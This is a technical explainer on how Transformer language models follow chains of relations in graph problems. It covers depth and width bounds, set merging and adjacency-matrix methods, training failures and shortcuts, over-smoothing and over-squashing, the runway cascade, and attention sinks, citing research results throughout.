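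Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of relations *k*, but their bound is too low to constrain models of this size. It requires at least *k*/(8*pdH*) layers, where *p* is the number of bits per number, *d* the vector size and *H* the number of heads. For the smallest GPT-2 with 32-bit numbers, this is *k* divided by about 2.4 million, so one layer would satisfy it for any realistic question. The theorem also assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the person in the question, while in the tree model they depend on the goal. The growth in depth is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't imply for these models.

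### Larger models

Guo and colleagues gave Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, similar two-step chains in ordinary sentences. Adding a single irrelevant chain halved the probability of the right answer, as if the model were guessing between the two endpoints. After brief training on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, it also handled prompts with four. A model that follows the chain step by step would generalise this way, but the researchers inferred that mechanism from Llama2-7B's answers and from the small model's behaviour.

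In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked how long a chain models can learn to follow in one forward pass. Their graphs have a central node with several branches of equal length. Given the end of one branch, the model must name that branch's first node. Unlike in the tree experiments, each training run used only one branch length, so the model couldn't start with easy cases.

A small model with eight layers learned this for branches of three nodes but not four, and adding layers or heads didn't help. Eight layers are enough to climb longer branches at one edge per layer, so the difficulty was in learning the method. When the model succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the correct branch and ran backward from the end. When it failed, its attention spread evenly over all branches.

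Much larger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned branches of up to five nodes after additional training. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven with a few examples in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off. None of the models learned anything from training on branches of six, but some that had trained on shorter branches did better than chance at six and beyond, so they could apply a method to branches too long to learn it from.

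The large models' mistakes also suggest that they climb the branch. On branches longer than those in training, they often named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first, as if they had stopped partway up. Such mistakes made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. Xu and colleagues examined attention only in the small model, so the evidence for the large ones is indirect.

Language models still have trouble with long chains when they write out intermediate steps. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight frontier models on simple proofs in Prolog, a programming language for logic, in which each step follows from the one before. Beyond ten steps, accuracy fell toward chance, mainly because the models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved. Longer chains and longer prompts separately lowered accuracy.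 The study looked only at answers and written reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether the errors began inside a forward pass or in the text.

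## Covering several relations in one layer

The tree-climbing model mostly followed one relation per layer, but its register tokens let it cover several edges at once by passing on partial paths. If every token built and passed on partial paths in every layer, the distance covered would grow exponentially with the number of layers. Some small models learn this method, but training often fails to produce it even in models with enough layers.

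### Merging sets

Suppose the problem graph is a chain of nine nodes, 1→2→…→9, and the Transformer has one token per node. Each token stores a set of nodes that its own node leads to. At the start, a set contains only the node itself and the next one, so token 1 holds {1, 2}. In every layer, each token attends to the token for the farthest node in its set and adds that token's set to its own. For token 1, this goes as follows:

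| Layer | Token 1 attends to | Set it receives | Its set afterwards | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | token 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 2 | token 3 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| 3 | token 5 | 5 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 8 |

The doubling depends on all the tokens updating in parallel. If only token 1 updated, token 3 would still hold {3, 4} in layer 2, and token 1 would gain only one step per layer.

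A GNN that passes messages along the chain would need seven rounds from the same start. Its hop limit comes from using the same edges in every round. The Transformer computes new edges in each layer, and in layer 3 it connects two nodes that are four hops apart in the problem graph. It couldn't compute that edge earlier because token 1's query has to contain a 5, which only arrives in layer 2.

### Powers of the adjacency matrix

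A related scheme triples the distance covered with each layer. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, using undirected graphs, where the task is to determine for every pair of nodes whether a path joins them. Each node is one token, and its vector has two halves. The first half is the node's row of the identity matrix $I$, which serves as its name. The second is its row of the adjacency matrix $A$, which lists its neighbours and includes the node itself. Together, the tokens form the matrix $[I, A]$.

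Their simplified Transformer has no MLPs and no softmax, and each layer attaches its output to the token's vector instead of adding it in. If the learned matrix that computes the scores is the identity, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. For all pairs at once, that gives $I\cdot I+A\cdot A=I+A^2$. The layer multiplies these scores by the tokens' vectors:

$$(I+A^2)\,[I,\;A]=[\,I+A^2,\;A+A^3\,]$$

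An entry of $A^3$ counts the three-step routes between two nodes. Because self-loops allow a step to stay in place, the entry is positive whenever the nodes are at most three hops apart.

Take a chain of ten nodes. Node 1 has the neighbour list {1, 2}, node 2 has {1, 2, 3} and node 3 has {2, 3, 4}. Node 1's score for another node is the number of names their lists share, and its score for itself is one higher. That makes 3 for itself, 2 for node 2, 1 for node 3 and 0 for all the rest. It then adds up the three neighbour lists with these scores (the last six entries are all zero):

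$$3\,(1,1,0,0)+2\,(1,1,1,0)+1\,(0,1,1,1)=(5,6,3,1)$$

Node 4 now appears in node 1's vector, so one layer has covered three hops.

After that layer, node 1's list runs from 1 to 4 and node 7's from 4 to 10. The two lists share node 4, so in the second layer node 1 gives a positive score to node 7, whose vector contains node 10. Two layers have covered 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 hops, the whole chain. A two-layer GNN whose nodes start with only their own names covers two hops, from node 1 to node 3. It would need nine layers to reach node 10, or eight if its nodes also started with neighbour lists.

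The difference between doubling and tripling comes from how a token finds its partner. In set merging, token 1 attends to the token named at the end of its set. With matrix powers, any overlap between two lists is enough, so node 1 can use a node whose list begins where its own ends. Node 7's list, for example, extends three hops back towards node 1 and three hops onward.

This example is easier than a real prompt in two ways. First, the neighbour lists are given, while a Transformer that reads "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" has to collect each fact in one token. Second, nodes on separate chains get exactly zero, so Ye and colleagues' model can count any positive value as a connection. This lets it detect very weak signals. The model divides by the number of nodes in each layer, so the final value for nodes 1 and 10 is only 0.0001. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so an ordinary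 Transformer has to tell weak true signals from weak false ones.

### A small model that learned to merge

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that models can learn set merging without having it built in. The model had six layers with one head each. Each prompt listed the edges of a directed graph without cycles, then a start and a goal, and the model had to name the next node on a path between them. Because the edges came in random order, the researchers left out the causal mask so that every token could attend to every other.

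They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model must search before it finds the goal or rules out all the other branches. Random graphs make poor training data because their lookahead is usually only one or two, and a model trained on them had low accuracy at a lookahead of five. They therefore built a balanced training set in which all lookaheads up to 20 were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. After 883 million of these examples, the model was almost perfect on new graphs of every kind they tested.

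To find out how it worked, they reconstructed the computation separately for each input. They set each attention weight in turn to zero or to the largest weight in its row, and marked it as important if the score of the correct answer dropped or a later important weight changed. They then swapped node names and removed position information in the prompt to see what information the query and key behind each important weight had used. Finally, they worked forward from the first layer, keeping only the operations whose inputs could have come from earlier layers and whose results reached the output. A prompt of 128 tokens has about 98,000 weights across six layers, so the method suits only small models.

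Saparov and colleagues did this for 2,000 inputs. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path, an unbroken series of merges led from that node's token in the first layer to the last token in the final layer. Merging explained almost all the inputs in the trained models but not in an untrained model, so the method doesn't detect merging in every model. It could still have missed other mechanisms, because the researchers discarded every attention operation that was neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal. They acknowledge that the model may use other rules alongside merging.

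The merges were often smaller than they could have been, so the model's reach grew by less than a factor of two per layer. The model had more layers than its graphs required, so it didn't need to double its reach at each one. The smaller merges may explain why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

In some layers, a token attended strongly to every token except one, and the information came from the exception. Suppose five tokens have the names (1,0,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0,0) and so on, and a head gives a weight of 0.25 to each of the first four and 0 to the fifth. Its output is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0), and an MLP can tell from the zero which token the head left out. An attention map that keeps only the strongest edges would omit the edge to that token. Because an important weight can be near zero, the researchers tested each weight by raising it as well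 as by removing it.

### Trouble with larger graphs

The same researchers then trained eight-layer models on increasingly large graphs, with 14 models at each size that started from different random parameters. The share of models that learned the task, meaning they reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training data, fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the models larger didn't fix this. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger models improved faster at first, but their size had no clear relation to how many examples they needed to solve the task. The pattern was similar when each edge was an English sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and in models with a causal mask and a more modern positional encoding. Training the models to write out their search steps made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

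Saparov and colleagues concluded that future Transformers would not solve the search task with standard training. That goes beyond their evidence, which comes from small models trained only on this task, and they say that much larger models might behave differently. Large language models have also learned from far more varied data. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the leading models of the time were almost perfect on connectivity in small graphs. The experiments do show that training can rarely find a method even when the architecture can implement it.

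### The right answers from the wrong rule

Ye and colleagues found a different way that training can fail. They trained two-layer Transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of an edge. On new graphs of the same kind, the models got every pair right in almost every graph. But when the models were tested on two separate chains of ten nodes, and on two separate groups of ten in which every node is linked to every other node in its group, the share of graphs without a mistake fell to nearly zero. More layers and a wide search over training settings didn't help.

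Whether the models lacked the depth depends on how far *L* layers can reach. Ye and colleagues proved that *L* layers of their simplified model can get every pair right on any graph in which connected nodes are at most $3^L$ hops apart. They also proved that no choice of non-negative weights can do so for all graphs with a distance of $3^L+1$. If the model never predicts a false connection, a score between two tokens requires their lists to overlap, so the reach can at most triple per layer. If it does predict one on some graph, one can construct a graph with a longer path on which the model still makes that false prediction.

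The measured limits were the same. Trained two-layer models were reliable for pairs up to nine hops apart and three-layer models for pairs up to 27, although their weights were not constrained to be non-negative. A standard two-layer Transformer was also reliable only up to nine hops. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine hops apart, so a lack of layers does not explain the failure on two chains.

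The models had learned a shortcut based on how many neighbours a node has. If the matrix that computes the scores is all ones instead of the identity, the score between two nodes is the product of the lengths of their neighbour lists, not the number of names the lists share. In a random graph, this score is a fairly good guide to whether two nodes are connected, because nodes with many neighbours tend to belong to the same large connected part. In a graph made of two separate groups of ten, every node has the longest list possible for its group, so the shortcut wrongly predicts that the groups are connected.

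Under a few simplifying assumptions, a trained model's weights are a mixture of these two matrices, so we can track how their proportions change during training. At first both parts grow, because many pairs are easy and either rule gets them right. Later, the two kinds of hard graph have opposite effects on the shortcut. Connected nodes too far apart for the model's layers strengthen it, because matrix powers can't reach them and only the shortcut can lower the error. Graphs with several separate parts weaken it, because it predicts false connections between the parts.

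The remedy is therefore to train only on graphs within the model's limit. A standard two-layer Transformer trained on random graphs with distances of at most nine did well on the two chains and improved on the two dense groups. However, the training graphs had to include distances up to the limit. One-layer models, whose limit is three hops, failed at distance three if they had seen only distances of one and two. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

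This only partly answers Saparov and colleagues. Ye and colleagues' models fitted their training data with a rule that didn't carry over to other graphs, while Saparov and colleagues' models failed to fit the training data at all. The balanced set already excluded shortcuts, and in theory eight layers of merging can search more than 100 steps, far more than a graph of 31 nodes requires. So Saparov and colleagues had in effect already applied the remedy of keeping within the limit.

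The two tasks also differ in ways that could affect learning. Ye and colleagues gave each token a complete neighbour list and trained the model on all 400 node pairs of a 20-node graph at once. Saparov and colleagues gave the edges as separate tokens and trained the model on only one answer per graph. Nobody has yet varied these two features separately, so it is still unclear why larger graphs are so much harder to learn.

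### More loops and other graphs

Saparov and colleagues suggested that looped Transformers, which run the same layer repeatedly, might do better. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, using a simplified layer that triples its reach with each pass, much like Ye and colleagues' model. They trained it with three passes on graphs made of eight separate four-node paths, then froze it and tested it on two separate paths of 16 nodes. With six passes it got every pair of nodes right. With fewer it missed connections, and with more it began to connect the two paths.

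Three passes should cover 27 hops, more than the 15 in a 16-node path. The extra passes were needed because the signal between distant nodes has to grow strong enough to cross a threshold, like the 0.0001 in the ten-node chain. The false connections come from a small bias from training. After three passes, the model still hasn't spread information perfectly evenly within each path, and it reduces its average error by mixing in a little of every node in the graph. Each further pass magnifies this mixing until separate paths look joined. Training with more passes shrinks the bias and widens the useful range.

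The shape of the problem graph can matter more than its size. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, put the graph into the training data instead of the prompt. Their four-layer models saw the names of two nodes and had to say whether the first led to the second. On a grid whose edges all point right or up, larger models learned this better. On ten separate chains with the same total number of nodes, a larger model didn't bring a comparable gain, but longer chains did. In a grid, each node can have coordinates, and one node leads to another exactly when neither coordinate has to decrease, so the model can compare coordinates instead of following a path. Separate chains don't have such simple coordinates.

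### How many layers connectivity requires

These models reach at most $3^L$ hops, so the number of layers they need grows with the logarithm of the longest distance. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, examined whether any Transformer could do this with fewer layers. They compared Transformers with massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of data-processing systems in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds. A token corresponds to a machine, the size of its vector to the machine's memory, and a layer to a round.

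They proved that a Transformer can imitate any such computation with a number of layers proportional to the number of rounds. So a number of layers proportional to log *N* is enough to decide connectivity in a graph with *N* nodes and edges, even if the size of the vectors grows much more slowly than *N*. For directed graphs, as in Saparov and colleagues' task, their construction needs larger vectors, whose size grows slightly faster than the square root of *N*. In a graph with very many edges, that square root is roughly the number of nodes, so each vector has room for one set of nodes. They don't know whether smaller vectors would be enough.

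They also tested real models on connectivity questions. With 1,000 training examples, a Transformer with 60 million parameters was right 92.9% of the time, and the best GNN 94.0%. With 100,000 examples, the Transformer reached 98.0%, but the GNN only 94.4%. This is consistent with a GNN's limited reach, although the models also differ in other ways.

Their proof that narrow Transformers need logarithmic depth assumes the one-versus-two-cycles conjecture, which is unproved. The conjecture concerns a graph that is either a single ring of *n* nodes or two rings of *n*/2 nodes each. Like the six-atom ring and the two triangles, the two cases look identical locally. The conjecture is that machines whose memory grows more slowly than *n* need a number of rounds proportional to log *n* to tell them apart. If someone found a faster method, the proof would no longer support the lower bound.

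By late 2026, the conjecture had been neither proved nor disproved. In October of that year, *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (Chang and Quek, 2026) described it as "widely-believed" and treated logarithmic time as a barrier for machines with small memories. According to *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025), the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that some problem solvable with logarithmic memory cannot be solved in parallel in fewer than logarithmically many rounds. A proof would therefore settle a general question about computation as well as the one about rings.

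Chang and Quek also list ways around the barrier, two of which have counterparts in Transformers. In certain planar graphs, node coordinates make it possible to compute approximate distances in a constant number of rounds, much as coordinates make a grid easy for Roy and Saparov's models. If a single machine has memory of about *n*, connectivity also takes only a constant number of rounds.

A token with a large vector corresponds to that one large machine. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) showed in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* that two layers can tell one ring from two if vector size grows in proportion to *n*. The graph has only *n* edges in either case, so one token can collect them all, and its MLP, which the proof allows to compute any function, can then compute the answer. They consider such lower bounds brittle because a slight increase in vector size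 removes them.

Yehudai and colleagues also proved a bound that assumes no conjecture. It applies to finding two nodes with edges in both directions between them, when each token starts as a row of the adjacency matrix. The product of the number of layers, the number of heads, the vector size and the bits per number must then grow at least in proportion to *n*. With vectors of size √*n*, the number of layers has to grow almost as fast as √*n*, so logarithmic depth isn't enough.

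*Lost in Tokenization* (2026) gives a separate argument that Transformers with a fixed number of layers can't decide connectivity, even if their vectors grow as fast as some fixed power of the input length. A certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can simulate such a Transformer. If the Transformer could decide connectivity, so could these circuits, and they could then solve every problem that needs only a logarithmic amount of memory. Complexity theorists generally believe that the circuits can't do this, but this is also unproven.

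None of these bounds is a reason for current language models to fail on problem graphs of ordinary size. Their vectors have up to tens of thousands of numbers, which is more than the number of nodes in most problems people put in a prompt. Covering a chain of a million nodes would take 13 triplings or 20 doublings, and large models have more layers than that. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* gives a construction, with computer-checked proofs, in which a model with *k* layers looks $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead before each move in a search, so its range is nine steps with six layers and 513 with twelve. The first two layers collect the edges, the last chooses the move, and each layer in between doubles the range. Looking ahead reveals only whether the goal is within range. If it isn't, the model has to try branches one by one, so a longer range doesn't guarantee an efficient search.

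Most of these schemes also let every token attend to every other. The models of Ye and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues have no causal mask, nor does the look-ahead construction. In a language model, the causal mask allows two facts to be merged only at the token for the later one. If "A leads to B" comes first and "B leads to C" second, the second fact's token can record that A leads to C, but the first fact's token will never contain C, however many layers the model has.

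## Where information is lost between tokens

The causal mask permanently hides later facts from earlier tokens. Information can also fade along the connections the mask allows. For example, a token may receive "A leads to B" in one layer but retain too little of it to use several layers later. GNN researchers have long studied such losses as under-reaching, over-smoothing and over-squashing, and Lee examines which of them affect Transformers.

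Under-reaching occurs when a GNN has too few layers for information to get from one node to another. The token graph has no such hop limit because attention connects tokens directly. When a Transformer has too few layers to follow a long chain in the problem graph, the connection between the tokens exists, but the query that would select it is missing.

### Over-smoothing

An attention head outputs a weighted average, and repeated averaging makes token vectors more alike. Suppose each layer in the three-token example only applied the same attention weights, with no residual connection or MLP. Token 1 attends only to itself, so its vector would never change. After ten layers, 96% of token 2's vector and 94% of token 3's would come from token 1, and the three vectors would be almost identical. GNN researchers call this over-smoothing, and Transformer researchers call it rank collapse.

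Lee cites a 2024 proof that pure attention always collapses in this way, at an exponential rate, if there is a token that all the others can attend to, directly or through other tokens. With a causal mask, the first token always meets this condition.

Real Transformers contain more than attention. If a residual connection supplied half of each new state, token 2 in the example would still have 24% of its own vector after ten layers instead of 4%. Layer normalisation can stop the collapse in some cases but not others, as Lee and Clark (2026) note in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*. GNNs rarely have more than six layers, partly because of over-smoothing, but the largest Llama 3.1 model works with 126. Complete collapse therefore describes attention alone, and the question for trained models is how strong the remaining tendency to collapse is.

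In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single attention step makes tokens alike, including the effects of the residual connection and the value and output matrices. They showed that spreading attention more evenly doesn't necessarily make tokens more alike. For example, suppose a head subtracts half of whatever a token attends to. If each token attends only to itself, its vector shrinks by half and keeps its direction. If each token attends evenly to all tokens, the head subtracts half of their average, which removes some of what the tokens have in common and leaves their differences intact.

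In four language models with up to eight billion parameters, about half of the heads met a condition under which more even attention must make the tokens more similar, and only a few met the opposite condition. Replacing the attention weights in LLaMA3-8B with equal ones considerably raised the average similarity between tokens. So more even attention does tend to make tokens more similar in trained models, although this experiment leaves out the MLPs, which could push tokens apart again.

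Some smoothing is also useful, since tokens have to share information. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) argues for more smoothing, as its title indicates.

### The sensitivity bound

Over-squashing is a loss of sensitivity to particular inputs. Alon and Yahav described it in GNNs, where the number of nodes that feed into one state can grow exponentially with each layer while the size of the state stays fixed. Researchers measure it by changing the initial vector of a token *s* by a tiny amount and calculating how far the vector of a later token *d* moves. The sensitivity of *d* to *s* is the change in *d* divided by the change in *s*. If it is close to zero, *d* has in effect lost the information in *s*.

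In one layer, a change in *s* can reach *d* in two ways. If *s* and *d* are the same token, the residual connection carries it along. It can also arrive in a message, which the attention weight $A_{ds}$ scales down. The value matrix, the MLP and the normalisation may then amplify it, by at most some constant factor *C*. One layer therefore gives a limit of $C(I+A)_{ds}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ the attention matrix. Over *L* layers these limits multiply:

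$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_d^{(L)}}{\partial h_s^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^{L}\left[(I+A^{(L)})\cdots(I+A^{(2)})(I+A^{(1)})\right]_{ds}$$

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, derived a bound of this kind for the last token of a text. Lee and Clark extended it to any two tokens and any range of layers. For two layers, the product is

$$(I+A^{(2)})(I+A^{(1)})=I+A^{(1)}+A^{(2)}+A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$$

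If *s* and *d* are different tokens, the entry of $I$ is zero. The two middle terms use the direct edge from *s* to *d*, one in the first layer and the other in the second. The last term adds up the two-step routes, including those through tokens in between. In the three-token example, with *s* = 1 and *d* = 3, the direct edge contributes 0.212 twice and the two-step routes contribute 0.391, for a total of 0.815. Only 0.057 of the total passes through token 2.

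Attention rollout multiplies the same matrices but halves each one, so its figure is 0.815 divided by four, or 0.20. Rollout therefore computes an upper limit on influence, up to a constant factor, which is another reason its maps can differ so much from the measured effects.

The bound is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, even if *C* is only 2, it contributes a factor of about a billion over thirty layers, so a tiny matrix entry doesn't force the actual sensitivity to be small. Second, the bound is only an upper limit, so a large entry doesn't guarantee high sensitivity.

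The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) objects that this neglects the queries and keys. For multi-step reasoning, the omission is as serious here as in rollout, because the result of one lookup selects the next fact through the query. The bound limits only the influence that travels through the value vectors and the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues, like Lee and Clark, made the simplification openly, to show how a token's position matters.

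### Many routes from the first token, one from the last

The causal mask gives early tokens far more routes to the end of a text than later ones. In a text of ten tokens and a model with four layers, information from token 1 can reach the last position by 220 routes, where a route is the sequence of tokens it passes through. Information from token 9 has four routes, one for each layer in which it can move to token 10. Information from token 10 has only one, because it must stay in place in every layer.

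To see how this affects the bound, suppose every token divides its attention evenly among the tokens it may attend to. After four layers, token 1 accounts for 30% of the last token's row in the product matrix, token 5 for 7%, token 9 for 3% and the last token itself for 9%. Barbero and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the last token depends only on the first as the number of layers goes to infinity. They call this a limiting case that many mechanisms prevent in practice.

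This asymmetry matters because a language model predicts the next word from the last token's vector alone. Information computed at earlier tokens must reach that vector to affect the prediction. Lee points out that the last token also receives information from the most tokens and has the fewest opportunities to preserve and refine its own.

Trained models don't spread their attention evenly, and attention that picks out the right token can pass on its information in one step from anywhere in the text. Tokens with fewer routes are at a disadvantage that the attention weights have to make up for.

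### Different prompts with nearly the same final vector

Barbero and colleagues also proved that this vector can be nearly the same for different prompts. If two texts are identical except that the second repeats the last token once, the distance between their final vectors approaches zero as the texts get longer.

The proof compares the last tokens of the two texts layer by layer. Both start with the same vector, so the residual connections add the same thing. The attention scores are bounded, so in a long text each token gets only a tiny share of the attention, and the extra token hardly changes the average. The two last tokens therefore enter the next layer with almost the same vectors, and the argument repeats. The argument requires the extra token to be a repeat of the last one. If the two texts ended in different tokens, as in Lee's description of the result, the residual connection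 could keep their vectors apart.

Rounding makes this worse. Suppose one text has *n* tokens, all zeros except for a 1 at the end, a second text adds another 1, and the last token attends equally to every token. The share of 1s it receives is 1/*n* in the first text and 2/(*n* + 1) in the second. For *n* = 10 the shares are 0.10 and 0.18, and for *n* = 1,000 they are about 0.001 and 0.002. Many language models use a 16-bit format, bfloat16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If the model adds either of the shares for *n* = 1,000 to a 1 in the residual stream, the result rounds to exactly 1, and no later layer can recover the difference. A model asked to count the 1s must then give a wrong answer for at least one of the texts.

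In Gemma 7B, after about 50 repeated digits, the vectors for two such prompts differed by little more than the smallest amount the number format could represent. When the digits varied, the vectors still moved closer together as the text grew, but more slowly. Adding a comma after every third digit kept them well separated, as the theory suggested.

The theorem also assumes that information about position fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always hold for rotary position encodings, which Gemma and many other models use. They also found the collapse with other encodings, but in an untrained single-layer network with random vectors.

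"Transformers need glasses!" tested a complete model, Gemini 1.5, which was Google's leading model at the time. In one test, the model had to name the last digit of a sequence of 1s that ended in 0. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". Naming the first digit of a sequence that started with 0 was much easier. Telling the model that the answer was not necessarily a 1 helped, and so did alternating 1s and 0s.

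In the counting tests, Gemini 1.5 had to add up a row of 1s, count the 1s in a sequence, or count how often a word occurred in a sentence. Errors grew quickly with length, even when the model wrote out intermediate steps. On long sequences of 1s, its most common answer was 100, whatever the real number, which suggests that it was estimating instead of counting.

These failures were observed first, and Barbero and colleagues developed the theory to explain them. The theory explains copying less directly than counting. The theorem compares texts that differ by one repeated token, and the copying test doesn't have that form, so Barbero and colleagues rely on the route counts to explain why the first digit is easier.

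Gemini 1.5 is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. The theorem applies to any Transformer that meets its conditions, however well trained, but designers can alter the architecture those conditions describe. Gemma 2, for example, restricts attention to a sliding window of nearby tokens in every other layer. Those layers average over a limited number of tokens, however long the text, but the other layers still average over all of it. Models can also count by running a program, although they still have to copy the text into it correctly.

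### Redundant information along the runway

Lee and Clark studied the indirect routes from one token to another, which pass through the tokens in between. They call these routes collectively the "runway". A token can give an earlier token a low weight, but it can't remove the information that the tokens in between have already absorbed from the earlier one.

Lee and Clark argue that attention is especially poor at filtering out information that all the sending tokens have absorbed alike. In the three-token example, token 3 gives its three senders scores of 1, 1 and 2. Adding (0.5, 0) to all three senders' vectors, with token 3's query unchanged, raises the scores to 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the weights stay at 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576. Since the weights add up to 1, the addition passes through in full, and token 3 receives (1.288, 0.788)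 instead of (0.788, 0.788). They call the build-up of such shared information over the layers the runway cascade.

The algebra is correct, but it proves less than the name suggests. It shows that shared information persists through attention, not that it grows or does harm. It holds the receiver's query fixed, although the receiver would normally absorb the shared information too, which would change its query and therefore its weights. Lee and Clark also note that the MLPs and the normalisation complicate the analysis.

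The remedy compares each earlier token *m* with the token immediately before the receiver, and treats similarity as a sign that the runway already contains *m*'s information. The model applies a sigmoid function to the dot product of the two tokens' vectors to get a number *r* between 0 and 1, multiplies the attention weight of *m* by 1 − *r*, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. For example, if *m* has a weight of 0.4 and an *r* of 0.75, and the only other token has a weight of 0.6 and no reduction, the weights become about 0.14 and 0.86. The first token, the receiver and its predecessor are exempt from the reduction.

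This adds no parameters, because the comparison reuses the value vectors of one attention head. It has the same effect as adding log(1 − *r*) to the score, like the masks that scale edges up or down. But the message from *m* now depends on a third token, the receiver's predecessor, so the modified layer no longer fits the strict definition of message passing between pairs.

Lee and Clark trained standard and modified models with 50 to 750 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text. The largest gains came on texts longer than those in training:

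| Test | Standard | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a five-digit key in 1,280 tokens, after training on 1,024 | under 20% | over 60% |
| Prediction error on books, 1,024 tokens | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Prediction error on books, 2,048 tokens | 5.58 | 5.34 |
| Prediction error on books, 4,096 tokens | 7.07 | 6.80 |

At 1,216 tokens, the standard model found the key least often when it was in the middle of the text. The modified model had no such dip. Standard models needed about 150 million more parameters to match the modified model on texts of twice the training length.

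Lee and Clark predicted that the gains would be largest on long texts, where runways are longest, and this pattern supports their account. A simpler method that reduces attention by distance alone did worse, so the gain doesn't come only from favouring nearby tokens. However, comparing each token with the average of all earlier tokens worked about as well as comparing it with the receiver's predecessor, so the experiments don't show that the predecessor has a special role. Tokens in the modified model were more distinct than usual in the early and middle layers but less distinct in the last ones, so the modification doesn't reduce smoothing in every layer.

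On sequences no longer than those used in training, the improvement was small. The modified model also trained 31% slower, ran 10% slower and needed 14% more memory. It gained 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points on four of five reasoning benchmarks and lost 0.9 on the fifth. Lee and Clark interpret the largest gain, on the harder part of a set of science questions, as an advantage in multi-hop reasoning. But the two models scored 24.7% and 26.1% on these four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. The models were too small to answer them, so the experiments show better retrieval over long distances but not whether reasoning improves.

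### Attention sinks as a defect and as a brake

Attention sinks, which distort maps of information flow, also affect how fast information mixes. In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.8 (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). That token is usually a beginning-of-text marker with no content of its own.

The usual explanation for heads attending to the first token is that softmax weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to a head, so the unused weight has to go somewhere. Every token can attend to the first one, and the first token's value vector is small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token.

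There are good reasons to treat sinks as a defect. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that when a program saves memory by keeping only the most recent tokens, prediction errors rise by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens are dropped, and that keeping four of those early tokens fixes this. Sinks also make it harder to convert models to low-precision numbers. A gate on the attention output can remove the need for sinks by giving a head another way to output nothing.

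Barbero and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that sinks are useful because they slow mixing. If a head gives 90% of its weight to the first token, all its other edges share the remaining 10%. A typical edge then has a tenth of the weight it would have without a sink, and a route over two such edges has a hundredth. This greatly lowers the bound on how sensitive tokens are to one another. Tokens become more sensitive to the first token, but this does no harm if that token is the same marker in every text.

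In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word in a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the beginning marker was removed. This isn't clean evidence that the marker limits the spread, because a model that has always seen the marker in training may stop working without it. In small models trained for the same study, removing the marker raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

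The bound grows with the number of layers and heads and with the length of the text, so sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Both predictions held. The share of heads with a strong sink was 46% in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. In a separate experiment, models of about 120 million parameters were trained on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Sinks hardly formed with pieces of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones, although the models reached similar losses.

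A head can also limit mixing without a sink. If each token attends only to itself, it receives nothing from the others. Súkeník and colleagues call this diagonal attention and found it in 0.6% to 9.5% of the heads of three language models. They proved that, under conditions that trained models appear to meet, a sink is the only way for a head to output exactly zero. Either pattern is enough to prevent mixing, but the sink is usually easier to implement.

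A sink needs only one rule, "attend to the first token", while diagonal attention needs a matrix that matches every token to itself. Training penalises large matrices. In a simple case with 100 tokens at right angles to one another, the penalty for diagonal attention is ten times the penalty for a sink.

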